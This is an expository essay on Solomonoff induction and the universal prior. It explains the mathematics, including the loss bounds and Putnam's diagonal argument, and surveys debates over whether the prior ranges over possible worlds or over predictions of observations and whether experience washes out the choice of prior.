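# What the universal prior is a prior over, and whether experience washes it out

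## Solomonoff's universal prior and the two disputes about it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published it in 1964 in "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". The method treats every computer program as a possible source of the data. Each program starts with a weight, which is larger for shorter programs, and is discarded as soon as its output disagrees with the data. Together the starting weights give a probability to every possible string of data, and these probabilities make up the universal prior.

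Opinions of the method differ widely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) hold in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can now argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026) thinks in *Solomonoff Induction* that there is no universal prediction method if such a method has to be something a computer can carry out.

People who accept the mathematics still disagree about what the universal prior is a prior over. The candidates include possible worlds, ways of predicting data, an agent's own future experiences, and how much an agent cares about each world. They also disagree about whether the choice of prior matters once an agent has a lifetime of data. Both disagreements came up in 2010 in the comments under Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence.

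### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' rule

A Bayesian reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability. The prior is the set of probabilities that the reasoner assigns before any of the evidence in question. The posterior is the set that results from updating on the evidence, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior of H = (prior of H × probability of the evidence if H is true) ÷ (total probability of the evidence)

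The total at the end is the sum of prior times probability of the evidence for every hypothesis on the list. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a box that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, tosses it, and gets heads. The two-headed hypothesis contributes 1/2 × 1 to the total and the fair hypothesis 1/2 × 1/2, so the posterior for the two-headed coin is 2/3. A second head raises it to 4/5. A single tail would reduce it to zero, and no later run of heads could raise it again, because each update multiplies the current probability and zero times anything is zero.

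A hypothesis that starts at zero also stays at zero. The rule compares the hypotheses on the list only with each other. If the box held a third coin that was not on the list, weighted to land heads nine times in ten, the first tail would still leave this reasoner certain that the coin was fair.

The choice of prior therefore matters a good deal, but the usual Bayesian view gives little help in making it. As Sterkenburg describes that view, a rational reasoner must have coherent degrees of belief and update them by Bayes' rule, but is free to choose the prior. The prior expresses the reasoner's assumptions about what the data will be like, and nobody can justify those assumptions absolutely, so the promise of a "universal" prior is surprising.

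### Programs and reference machines

Solomonoff took his list of hypotheses from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, moves along an unlimited tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, whatever a step-by-step procedure can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate.

Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine can do the job of any other, because its input consists of a description of the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's input. The whole input is a program, and its length is the number of bits in it.

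There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to write the descriptions. A task that needs a ten-bit program on one machine may need a thousand-bit program on another. Measuring program length therefore requires choosing a machine, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine.

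The choice of machine has a limited effect in one respect. If machine A can run machine B's programs after reading a 200-bit translator, then anything with an n-bit program on B has a program of at most n + 200 bits on A. Those 200 bits, called the compiler constant, stay the same however long the object is, which is why many writers treat K as fairly objective. Sterkenburg is more cautious, because although the difference in complexity per bit vanishes as a sequence grows if the two machines are fixed in advance, a suitable choice of machines can make the two complexities of a given sequence differ by as much as one likes.

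### The universal prior as a sum over programs

Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the exact framework around 1970. It uses machines that read input bits and write output bits in order, without going back to change any. These machines can keep writing forever, which suits the prediction of an endless sequence.

Now feed a universal machine of this kind with the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

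M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To avoid counting anything twice, the sum includes a program only if no shorter opening part of it already yields x. For example, if the machine starts to print endless 1s after reading 000, then 0000 and 0001 also lead to endless 1s, but the sum counts only 000.

Solomonoff induction makes predictions by conditioning M on the observations so far, x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Rathmanner and Hutter see two old maxims in the universal prior. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, and every consistent program stays in the sum. William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest, which the prior reflects by giving the shortest programs the most weight.

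A machine with only three working programs is enough to show the arithmetic. This machine is far from universal, but the same calculation applies to a universal machine, which has infinitely many programs. The first program prints 1s forever and is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. The second prints 1010... and is 4 bits long, so its weight is 1/16. The third prints 111 and then 0s forever and is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64. All three outputs begin with 1, so M("1") is 8/64 + 4/64 + 1/64 = 13/64. The table gives each program's share of the remaining weight as the data come in.

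| Data so far | 1111... | 1010... | 111000... | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 9/13, about 0.69 |
| 11 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 111 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 8/9, about 0.89 |
| 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "1", the first and third programs both continue with another 1, and together they hold 9 of the 13 parts. After "11", the second program is ruled out and the other two agree on the next bit, so that bit is predicted with probability 1. The probability drops to 8/9 after "111", although nothing unexpected has happened, because the two remaining programs differ on the fourth bit.

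The odds between those two programs stay at 8 to 1 until the fourth bit arrives. Evidence cannot shift the odds between programs that have printed the same thing so far, so the 8 to 1 comes entirely from their lengths. On another reference machine, the program for 111000... might take 3 bits and the program for endless 1s might take 6. After seeing the same "111", an agent with that machine would give the next bit a 1/9 chance of being 1, while the first agent gives it 8/9. Whether the fourth bit is 0 or 1, it rules out one of the two programs, and the agents then agree.

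### The universal prior as a mixture

There is another way to write the universal prior, as a weighted average of probability distributions over sequences:

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + ...

Each ν is a distribution, each w is a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most one. In the toy case each distribution puts all its probability on a single sequence, and the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64.

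The mixture can also include distributions that are spread out, such as the one for a fair coin. The machine is deterministic, so the randomness comes from its input. An instruction of c bits can tell the machine to copy the rest of its input to its output. To produce a particular string of t bits this way, the input must consist of the instruction followed by the string itself, which has probability 2^(−c) × 2^(−t). The factor 2^(−t) is the probability a fair coin gives to any string of t bits, and 2^(−c) is the coin's weight in the mixture.

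The general case works the same way. Each program for a universal machine consists of a description of some machine and an input for that machine. Grouping the programs by the machine they describe turns the sum over programs into a mixture, where each machine's weight is the chance that coin tosses produce its description. Conversely, Sterkenburg reports a theorem that every mixture of the right kind with computable weights is also the sum over programs for some universal machine. Choosing a reference machine is therefore the same as choosing the weights.

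The theorem is awkward for anyone who values the universal prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, because the same priors also result from feeding suitable machines random input that does not come from a fair coin, and the simple link between a program's length and its weight then disappears. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. In his account, the predictions are good because of domination. One distribution dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. A mixture dominates each of its components, since M(x) is never smaller than any single term in the sum. The convergence theorems for universal priors depend on this property.

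The mixture's components can also be viewed as forecasters instead of candidate worlds, without changing any of the numbers. The mixture's prediction for the next bit is a weighted average of the components' predictions, and a component gains weight when it gave a high probability to what happened. The mixture never does worse than any component by more than a fixed total amount.

### Missing probability and uncomputability

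Under an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" add up to the probability of x. This can fail for the universal prior because some programs stop producing output. For example, a fourth program for the toy machine might be 5 bits long, print a single 1 and then run forever without printing anything else. Its weight of 2/64 would raise M("1") to 15/64, but M("11") and M("10") would stay at 9/64 and 4/64, which add up to 2/64 less than M("1"). An assignment that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. After "1", the next bit would now be 1 with probability 9/15 and 0 with probability 4/15. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale such probabilities so that they sum to one, which here restores 9/13 and 4/13.

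No algorithm can, in general, remove the programs that stall and keep the rest, because none can tell a program that has stalled forever from one that will print again after a very long calculation. Levin's framework keeps them all, and the resulting class of semimeasures has members that dominate every other member, unlike the class of computable probability measures. Sterkenburg therefore regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. Some writers have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends. He objects that if the framework can encode any prediction problem in bits, one could encode the end of the universe in bits too.

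No computer can calculate the universal prior's predictions either. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose some program computes a predictor that eventually gets every computable sequence right. We can then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Since the universal prior does, it is not computable.

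We can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever its output begins with x. The total climbs towards M(x) and never exceeds it, but we can't tell at any stage how far it still has to go. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can move up and down before it settles. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictions steadily from below. If one could, we could wait until its estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, write a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor keeps failing.

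### The 2010 discussion

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a long interest in decision theory, discussed the universal prior in a post mainly about why humans are as good at philosophy as they are, when evolution had no obvious reason to make them so. To show that a mind can be highly intelligent but incapable of philosophy, he gave the example of an agent that maximises expected utility and has a universal prior based on Turing machines. He wrote that it "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong", but gave no argument for this. He took it as a recent discovery that the universal prior is likely to be wrong or incomplete, and asked whether its wrongness is an objective truth.

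Many commenters did not see it as a discovery. One asked what it could mean to realize that a prior is wrong, since the prior determines how a Bayesian agent changes its mind. Another answered that a prior is wrong if it gives zero weight to the true state of the world, as a universal prior would if the universe contained something that no program can compute.

This answer assumes that the prior ranges over states of the world, which other participants denied. One of them argued that Solomonoff induction assigns prior probabilities to strings of bits, which one can think of as an agent's possible sensory inputs. Every finite string is printed by some program, so none has probability zero, whatever kind of physics produced it. The reply was that this confuses a prior with something else, because a prior assigns credence to hypotheses, meaning possible states of the world that generate the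 strings.

Each side can find support in the definition. M is a function of strings, and in the toy case 13/64 is the probability of the string "1". But M gets its values from a sum over programs, and 8/13 is one program's share after that string is observed. The formula leaves open whether to think of a program as a world. One participant had argued that an agent with a prior over computable universes could never recover in an uncomputable one, but later withdrew the argument on the ground that the programs generate sensory input and do not define universes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, suggested thinking of the programs in AIXI as all the computable ways of predicting the universe. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which chooses actions by expected reward under a universal prior.

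The dispute about experience began in the same exchange. The commenter who took the prior to be about strings also thought that its details hardly matter, because sensory data overwhelms an intelligent agent's original prior soon after birth. In the commenter's view, only a prior that assigns probabilities of zero or one, or is crazy in some similar way, could interfere with learning. The commenter held that agents converge on accurate beliefs because of updating, and that the prior has very little to do with it.

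The objectors pointed out that the updating is just Bayes' rule, and that every probability in the rule comes from the prior. They mentioned anti-inductive priors, under which a long run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. A simpler example is the prior that gives every string of n bits probability 2^(−n). It contains no zeros, but it never learns anything, because after any data it still puts the chance of a 1 at one half. This refutes the claim that a prior only has to avoid zeros and ones to learn from experience. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that some large class of sensible priors all learn quickly, but when one objector asked for a definition of "reasonable" and a proof, nobody supplied either.

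Part of the argument was about words. The defender of swamping described agents as updating quickly or slowly. For example, after ten heads in a row, someone who has already watched a thousand tosses of the coin will barely change their estimate, while someone who knows that the coin belongs to a magician may change it a lot. An objector answered that the two people have different priors and that the update rule has no setting for speed. By the end the defender and the objector more or less agreed on this, which helps the objector because it means the speed of learning depends on the prior.

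The defender also quoted the AI researcher Shane Legg, who wrote in 2009 that the choice of reference machine does not matter except for very small data sets. The objector did not dispute this, but replied that Legg was comparing universal priors with one another, so his remark did not support the claim about reasonable priors in general.

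## The view that the prior ranges over possible worlds

If a prior assigns credence to possible states of the world, as one side held in 2010, then the universal prior can be read in a realist way, with each program as a candidate universe and its weight as the prior probability that this universe is the actual one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) similarly suggested trying to work out which program is running one's environment instead of trying to predict a sequence. The method then produces probabilities for programs, and forecasts follow from those probabilities.

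Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, treats the output of every program as the history of a universe. His machine prints 0s, 1s and commas. The string before the first comma is the state of the universe at its big bang, the next string is its state one step later, and so on. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all the programs, so that every computable universe exists. He then asks how likely it is that ours comes from a short program.

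Schmidhuber needs prior probabilities for the programs that might generate our universe, and he calls the universal prior the "obvious candidate". Our universe has been very regular so far, although it could have been much noisier. Many long programs reproduce this history and then continue differently, but the short ones have most of the weight. Schmidhuber therefore thinks that a short program probably runs our universe, and hopes that it will stay regular. A realist can accept this reasoning without believing in the other universes. If only one universe exists, a program's weight is the probability that it generates that universe. If they all exist, the weight is the probability that we live in the one it generates.

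Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, argues for the universal prior in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some maximum length. Suppose for simplicity that every program is exactly 20 bits long. If a universe needs only 5 bits of instructions, the machine running the program never reads the other 15, so 2^15 = 32,768 different programs generate that universe. A universe that needs 8 bits has 2^12 = 4,096 programs. We are then eight times as likely to be in the 5-bit universe, the same ratio that the universal prior gives.

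The preference for simplicity thus follows from treating all programs alike. This doesn't treat all universes alike, however, and the reference machine still determines which universes have short programs. The argument also depends on the universe being computable, so it doesn't apply to worlds that no program can generate.

### What a prior over worlds makes possible

A program for a universe computes all of it, including the parts that nobody observes. An agent can therefore assign a probability to a distant star having planets, even if it has no way to check. After updating, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs in which the star has planets and divides by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

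Scientific theories get probabilities in the same way. A theory such as Newton's mechanics is true in some candidate universes and false in others, and evidence confirms the theory when it raises the total probability of the universes where it is true. Someone who thinks that the prior is only about strings can still praise the theory for its predictions, but cannot use the prior to assign a probability that the theory is true.

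The difference matters most for decisions. Suppose a woman is choosing which of two vaccination charities to name in her will. Her own future observations will be much the same whichever she picks, so forecasts of them give her little reason to prefer either. She needs the probability that more children will survive if she picks one rather than the other, and a prior over worlds provides it.

### The cost of locating the observer

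In the toy case of the last section, we could test a program by comparing its output with the data bit by bit. This doesn't work for a program that generates a universe, because its output is a record of everything that happens. Any one person's observations make up a tiny part of that record and are probably encoded very differently from the data. A second program has to find the observer in the record and read off the data.

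Hutter makes this second program part of the theory. A universe program, q, generates the whole history. An observer program, s, takes that history as input and outputs what one observer sees. For a human observer, the data could be the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves from birth until now. The pair is acceptable if its output agrees with all the observations so far, and among acceptable pairs Hutter selects the one with the smallest total:

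Length(q) + Length(s)

His most extreme example shows why s has to count. Joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. The program that prints this string is very short, so it would be an excellent theory of everything if we judged it by q alone. But we can't predict anything with it until we know where in the string to look, and stating that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

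The same accounting applies to the Great Programmer. Schmidhuber observes that a program that runs all universes can be much shorter than a program that runs one particular noisy universe, and he finds the larger collection more attractive because it is simpler. But an observer who wants to predict anything must still pick out one universe by specifying its program. Hutter shows that the total length is then that of the ordinary theory plus a constant, so including all universes doesn't make the full description shorter.

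Specifying an observer's location within a single universe seems to take few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if we number them by date of creation, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Specifying our unremarkable place in a huge universe therefore adds very little to the length of the full description.

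111 bits is probably too low. A program can use a star's number in a list only if it can already recognise a star in raw physical data, and recognising a person is harder still. Giving the observer's coordinates in space and time avoids this problem, and Hutter thinks it would take only a few more bits. But the observer program must also translate nerve activity into a string of data, and he gives no estimate for that.

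The cost of location can change which theory wins. Take two made-up theories that both reproduce all the observations so far:

| Theory | Bits for the law | Bits for the location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler law | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| More complex law | 1,200 | 50 | 1,250 |

The simpler law is 200 bits shorter than the more complex one. But when the observer's location is included, the more complex law and its location are together 50 bits shorter, so that pair gets 2^50 times the weight, or about a million billion times. This could happen if the simpler law produces an enormous universe in which the observer's location takes many bits to specify.

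A realist may dislike this result, since where we are seems to have no bearing on which laws are simple. Bayes' rule can separate the two. The simpler world keeps its prior of 2^(−1000), and 2^(−300) becomes the probability of these observations if that world is actual. The product is still 2^(−1300). But the factor 2^(−300) does not follow from physics alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen observer program would pick out this observer, so the realist now has a rule about which observer one is likely to be as well as a prior over worlds. Some people make a rule of this kind, applied to momentary observers, central to their view.

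Hutter applies his own rule to the astronomical tables available in 1600. A geocentric model describes the planets more or less as astronomers saw them, so its observer program is simple. A heliocentric model describes the motions more simply, but its observer program must convert positions around the Sun into positions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better exactly when it saved more length in q than it added in s. Neither fits perfectly, so each also needs a list of corrections, whose length counts too. The heliocentric model is more accurate, so its list is shorter, and Hutter thinks this clearly settles the comparison in its favour.

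### Bridge hypotheses

In a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2013, Rob Bensinger treated the same problem as one in the design of artificial agents. To test a model of the world against its data, an agent needs a way to compare things in the model with things in the data. A bridge hypothesis is a proposal about how the two correspond, and the agent can revise it as it learns.

His example is an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow fields. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that each group of four colours shows the states of the four tiles next to it. On one hypothesis, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. This bridge is simple, but it requires fairly complicated laws for how the tiles change. Another hypothesis has much simpler laws and a more complicated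 bridge. Both hypotheses fit every colour so far but predict different colours next.

Cai therefore can't work out the physics first and add the bridge afterwards. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. But requiring them to be extremely simple will lead Cai to conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

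Bensinger admits in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that the division is awkward. A designer who permanently separates physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses might penalise complexity too heavily in one of the two groups. A scheme that suits one kind of brain might also fail when the agent extends its visual cortex onto new hardware. Hutter's rule weights every bit equally, which is also a choice about how to penalise complexity. If each bit of law counted double in the example above, the totals would be 2,300 and 2,450, and the simpler law would win instead.

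Bensinger also argues, in "Solomonoff Cartesianism", that a Solomonoff inductor does not properly represent itself as part of the world. Descartes held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body, and Bensinger uses "Cartesian" for agents that treat their own experiences as separate from physical events. His main example is AIXI, which might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens, because all its hypotheses are about what it will observe next and none of them predicts that its observations will end when the hardware is crushed. He argues that allowing programs to halt would not help, because an instruction to halt takes extra bits and an agent that has never stopped observing has no data that favour programs with that instruction.

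AIXI's aims are limited in a similar way. Its reward is one of its inputs, so the rest of the world matters to its choices only as a means to that input. It has no way to represent an aim like that of the woman with the will, who cares about children she will never meet.

One reader replied that AIXI can acquire a bridge without anybody adding one. Some programs in the universal prior compute the physical state of the world, find the machine that runs AIXI, and output whatever that machine receives. If such programs are short, they will have most of the weight. The reader accepted that this fails once the machine no longer exists, because the machine then receives nothing for the program to output. The program can go on computing the world after that, but AIXI uses only the program's output.

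Bensinger calls the search for a better method naturalized induction, meaning induction for an agent that is part of the physical world it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a later approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains how it is meant to help with the problem.

### Whether the universal prior needs worlds at all

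The definition of the universal prior doesn't mention a universe, and a program counts towards the sum however it produces the data. One program might simulate billions of galaxies and print what a single camera records. Another program of the same length might print the same record without simulating any galaxies, and it would get the same weight. An opponent of the realist reading can conclude that the worlds are the readers' interpretation. Hutter gives this opponent some support, because in his theory of knowledge the string of bits is the only observation, and everything beyond it is a construction he calls "pure 'imagination'".

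The realist can reply that nobody has to stipulate that the programs contain worlds, because the shortest ones do. Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs in two parts. The first part creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the second selects one observer for output. He argues that a program that described the observer directly would be much longer, because it would need to contain all the information in that observer.

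This is plausible, because much of what we see follows from a few physical laws. But it is still a conjecture about programs nobody has written, and no general method exists for finding the shortest one.

Hutter remarks that if the universe program q in the best pair is not trivial, one might try to argue that this is evidence for an objective reality. The argument would need some work, since he already lists an objective world among his assumptions. Also, an observer program can contain the universe program as a subroutine. This leaves q empty and produces the same observations with a constant number of extra bits, so whether q is trivial depends partly on how we divide the code.

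A realist can accept this and point out that the machine computes the universe under either division. If the shortest way to produce a person's observations is to compute many things the person never sees, that is some reason to think those things exist. It is weaker evidence about what they are like, because two programs can differ in their unobserved parts and still print the same observations forever, and then only their lengths favour one over the other.

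## The view that the prior is a method for predicting observations

On the predictive reading, each program in the universal prior is a way of forecasting observations, and its weight determines how much its forecasts count. A forecasting method doesn't have to resemble the thing it forecasts, so someone who reads the prior this way can use it without deciding what kind of universe we live in.

Yudkowsky proposed this reading in 2010, in the comments under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. Another commenter had imagined a black box that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general, so a prior over computable universes gives no weight to a universe with such a box. The commenter argued that an agent with this prior could never believe that the box worked as described, however many hard mathematical problems the box solved, while a human would soon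 be convinced.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's predictions about the box would be as good as any human's. He therefore suggested thinking of AIXI's programs as ways of predicting the universe rather than as models of it. If a human's reasoning is computable, then the prior includes a program that reasons as that human does, even about things that no program can compute. As described earlier, one participant withdrew his objection about uncomputable universes on similar grounds.

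Yudkowsky had made the same point a year earlier in an online discussion that Wei Dai started. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, objected that the universal prior assumes the universe is computable, which he saw no reason to assume. Yudkowsky answered that the prior is an attempt to beat any computable probability distribution over the universe, not an assumption that the universe is computable. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat the prior in a prediction game. Such a human might come to believe in uncomputable physics, but the belief would not seem to bring any advantage.

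### Weighting forecasters by their success

Some participants in 2010 doubted that having the human among the programs helps. One thought that AIXI keeps only the programs that have been right about everything, which no human has been. Another pointed out that the prior also contains many bad predictors, and asked how AIXI could tell which predictors to follow.

The mixture form of the prior deals with both worries. Each distribution in the mixture can give probabilities to the next bit, so a forecaster doesn't have to be certain or always right. Sterkenburg shows that we can rewrite the mixture so that it combines these forecasts directly:

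mixture's probability for the next bit = w₁ × forecaster 1's probability + w₂ × forecaster 2's probability + ...

After each bit, the weights change according to this rule:

new weight of i = (old weight of i × probability that i gave to the actual bit) ÷ (sum of these products over all forecasters)

For example, suppose Ann gives a 90% chance of rain every day and Bob gives 50%. We start with a weight of 0.2 on Ann and 0.8 on Bob, so our forecast for the first day is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.31. After ten rainy days in a row, her weight is about 0.99 and our forecast is nearly 0.90. We never had to find out why it rains or how Ann makes her forecasts.

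Conditioning M gives the same predictions. After a string x, forecaster i has weight w(i)νᵢ(x) ÷ M(x), where w(i) is its starting weight. It gives a further bit b the probability νᵢ(xb) ÷ νᵢ(x), where xb means x followed by b. Multiplying the two gives w(i)νᵢ(xb) ÷ M(x), and the sum over all forecasters is M(xb) ÷ M(x).

A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that a program of this kind sounds like a way she could be, not a way the world could be. The other character answers with Laplace's rule of succession. After M ones and N zeros, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) that the next bit is 1. We can derive it by imagining a billiard ball that stops at a random point on a table. We then roll more balls and write 1 for each one that stops to the left of the first. But anybody can apply the rule to any sequence of ones and zeros without believing that a billiard table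 produced it.

Other rules work well in other worlds. For example, if we draw balls without replacement from a barrel that holds ten white and ten green ones, the probability that the next ball is white is (10 − M) ÷ (20 − M − N), where M and N are the numbers of white and green balls drawn so far. After one white ball, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 for another and the barrel rule gives 9/19. The character concludes that there is a duality between good ways of computing predictions and the worlds in which they work well. On the predictive reading, a rule only needs to have worked well on the data.

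### The bound on extra loss

We can compare forecasters by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4.

We add up the losses over a whole string. If a forecaster gives the actual bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, it loses 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. The product of the three probabilities is 1/16, which is 2^(−4). In general, the sum of the logs is the log of the product, and the product is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole string. Therefore:

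total loss of forecaster i on x = −log₂ νᵢ(x)

total loss of the mixture on x = −log₂ M(x)

Now subtract the first from the second. The mixture's extra loss is log₂ of νᵢ(x) ÷ M(x). The mixture dominates each of its components, so M(x) is at least w(i)νᵢ(x). Replacing M(x) by this smaller amount can only make the fraction larger, so:

extra loss ≤ log₂ [νᵢ(x) ÷ (w(i)νᵢ(x))] = −log₂ w(i)

If forecaster i starts with a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss never exceeds that forecaster's by more than 100 bits. Suppose the forecaster assigns probability 0.9 to each bit that occurs. Over a million bits it loses about 152,003 bits, and the mixture loses at most about 152,103. The average extra loss is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per observation, and this bound shrinks as the string gets longer.

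The 100 bits are a limit on how far the mixture's total loss can exceed the forecaster's. Each time the mixture gives the actual bit half the probability that the forecaster gave it, the excess grows by one bit. When the mixture does better than the forecaster, the excess shrinks. Yudkowsky's dialogue treats a newborn baby as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, so a universal predictor's total extra loss relative to the baby is at most about that much. The dialogue makes the same argument about the mathematician Terence Tao, supposing that a simulation of him would take a petabyte, which gives a limit of quadrillions of bits that is still finite. The size of each limit depends on the reference machine.

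The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from. It applies to every string separately and requires only that forecaster i have a positive weight. The bits could come from a fair coin, an uncomputable process, or an opponent who chooses each one to make the mixture predict badly. By contrast, the theorem that the mixture's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities assumes that the true distribution is in the mixture.

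Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, since the world might be too irregular, but he tried to show that induction works if any method does. He proposed predicting that observed frequencies will continue, which convinced few people. The bound on log loss is a more promising version of this defence.

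The guarantee is only relative, so if every computable forecaster does badly, the mixture may do badly too. It also covers only total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture may not converge on the right predictions even when one of its forecasters does. A forecaster whose probabilities for the correct outcomes approach 1 very slowly can lose an unlimited number of bits. The bound then allows the mixture to keep making occasional bad forecasts, as long as it does better in between.

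The bound also does not single out the universal prior. Abram Demski, who took part in the 2009 discussion, pointed out that other uncomputable distributions dominate it, so wanting to match every computable distribution is not a reason to choose the universal prior in particular.

### Log loss and the number of right guesses

Dai showed in 2009 that the guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. In his game, the universal predictor competes with a simple program that always guesses 0, and the score is the number of correct guesses. Someone with a machine that can compute the universal prior works out which bit the predictor gives the higher probability, and always writes the other one, so the predictor is wrong every time.

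The rival is right whenever the universal predictor guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, because if the predictor guessed only 0 from some point on, the rest of the sequence would be all 1s, and the predictor would eventually start guessing 1. So a trivial program beats the universal predictor by a number of correct guesses that grows without limit.

Yudkowsky replied that the bound applies to probabilities, not guesses. He compared the game to choosing between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, when someone always puts the tiger behind the door you are going to choose. He expected the universal predictor's probabilities to approach one half. It would still guess wrong every time, but by such small margins that its total loss would be only finitely greater than that of a forecaster who always gave each door a probability of one half.

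The bound shows that he was right. The fair coin loses exactly one bit per observation. If its weight in the mixture is 2^(−10), the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the coin over the entire sequence. The mixture gives the actual bit a probability of at most one half every time, so it loses at least one bit per observation, and its excess loss over the coin never shrinks. Each time it gives the actual bit a probability of 0.49, it loses about 0.029 bits more than the coin, so it can do this at most 343 times.

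This defends the predictor as a source of probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a door and meets the tiger every time. Yudkowsky thought that an opponent who can compute what the predictor cannot is a special case, and asked for a more natural example. Dai proposed a bet on a sequence built from the busy beaver numbers, which no program can generate.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

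Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap raises a more serious problem for the predictive reading. Carnap wanted to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam saw such a definition as a design for the cleverest possible learning machine.

Putnam set two conditions for a machine of this kind. It must eventually detect every computable pattern, so that if the data follow one, the probability it assigns to the correct next bit rises above one half and stays there. It must also be computable, meaning that a computer can carry out its method. Later versions state the second condition this way, while Putnam's own wording was slightly weaker.

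No predictor can meet both conditions, by the argument given earlier. For example, we can build a sequence against Laplace's rule one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the rule's probability that the next bit is 1. We write 0 if this is more than one half, and 1 otherwise.

| Step | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit we write | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
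| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

A very short program predicts the sequence 101010... perfectly. Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Since the program has no loss, the gap between their total losses grows without limit.

We could repair the rule by mixing it with the program for 101010.... But the new predictor would also be computable, so the same procedure would produce another sequence that it predicts badly and some other computable predictor gets exactly right. No computable predictor can therefore keep its loss within a fixed amount of every other computable predictor's loss.

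One of Putnam's examples of a computable pattern was a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate formal version of those methods must be able to as well. Carnap did not accept that a good method must detect every computable pattern, and answered that no physicist would take the law about primes seriously. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it.

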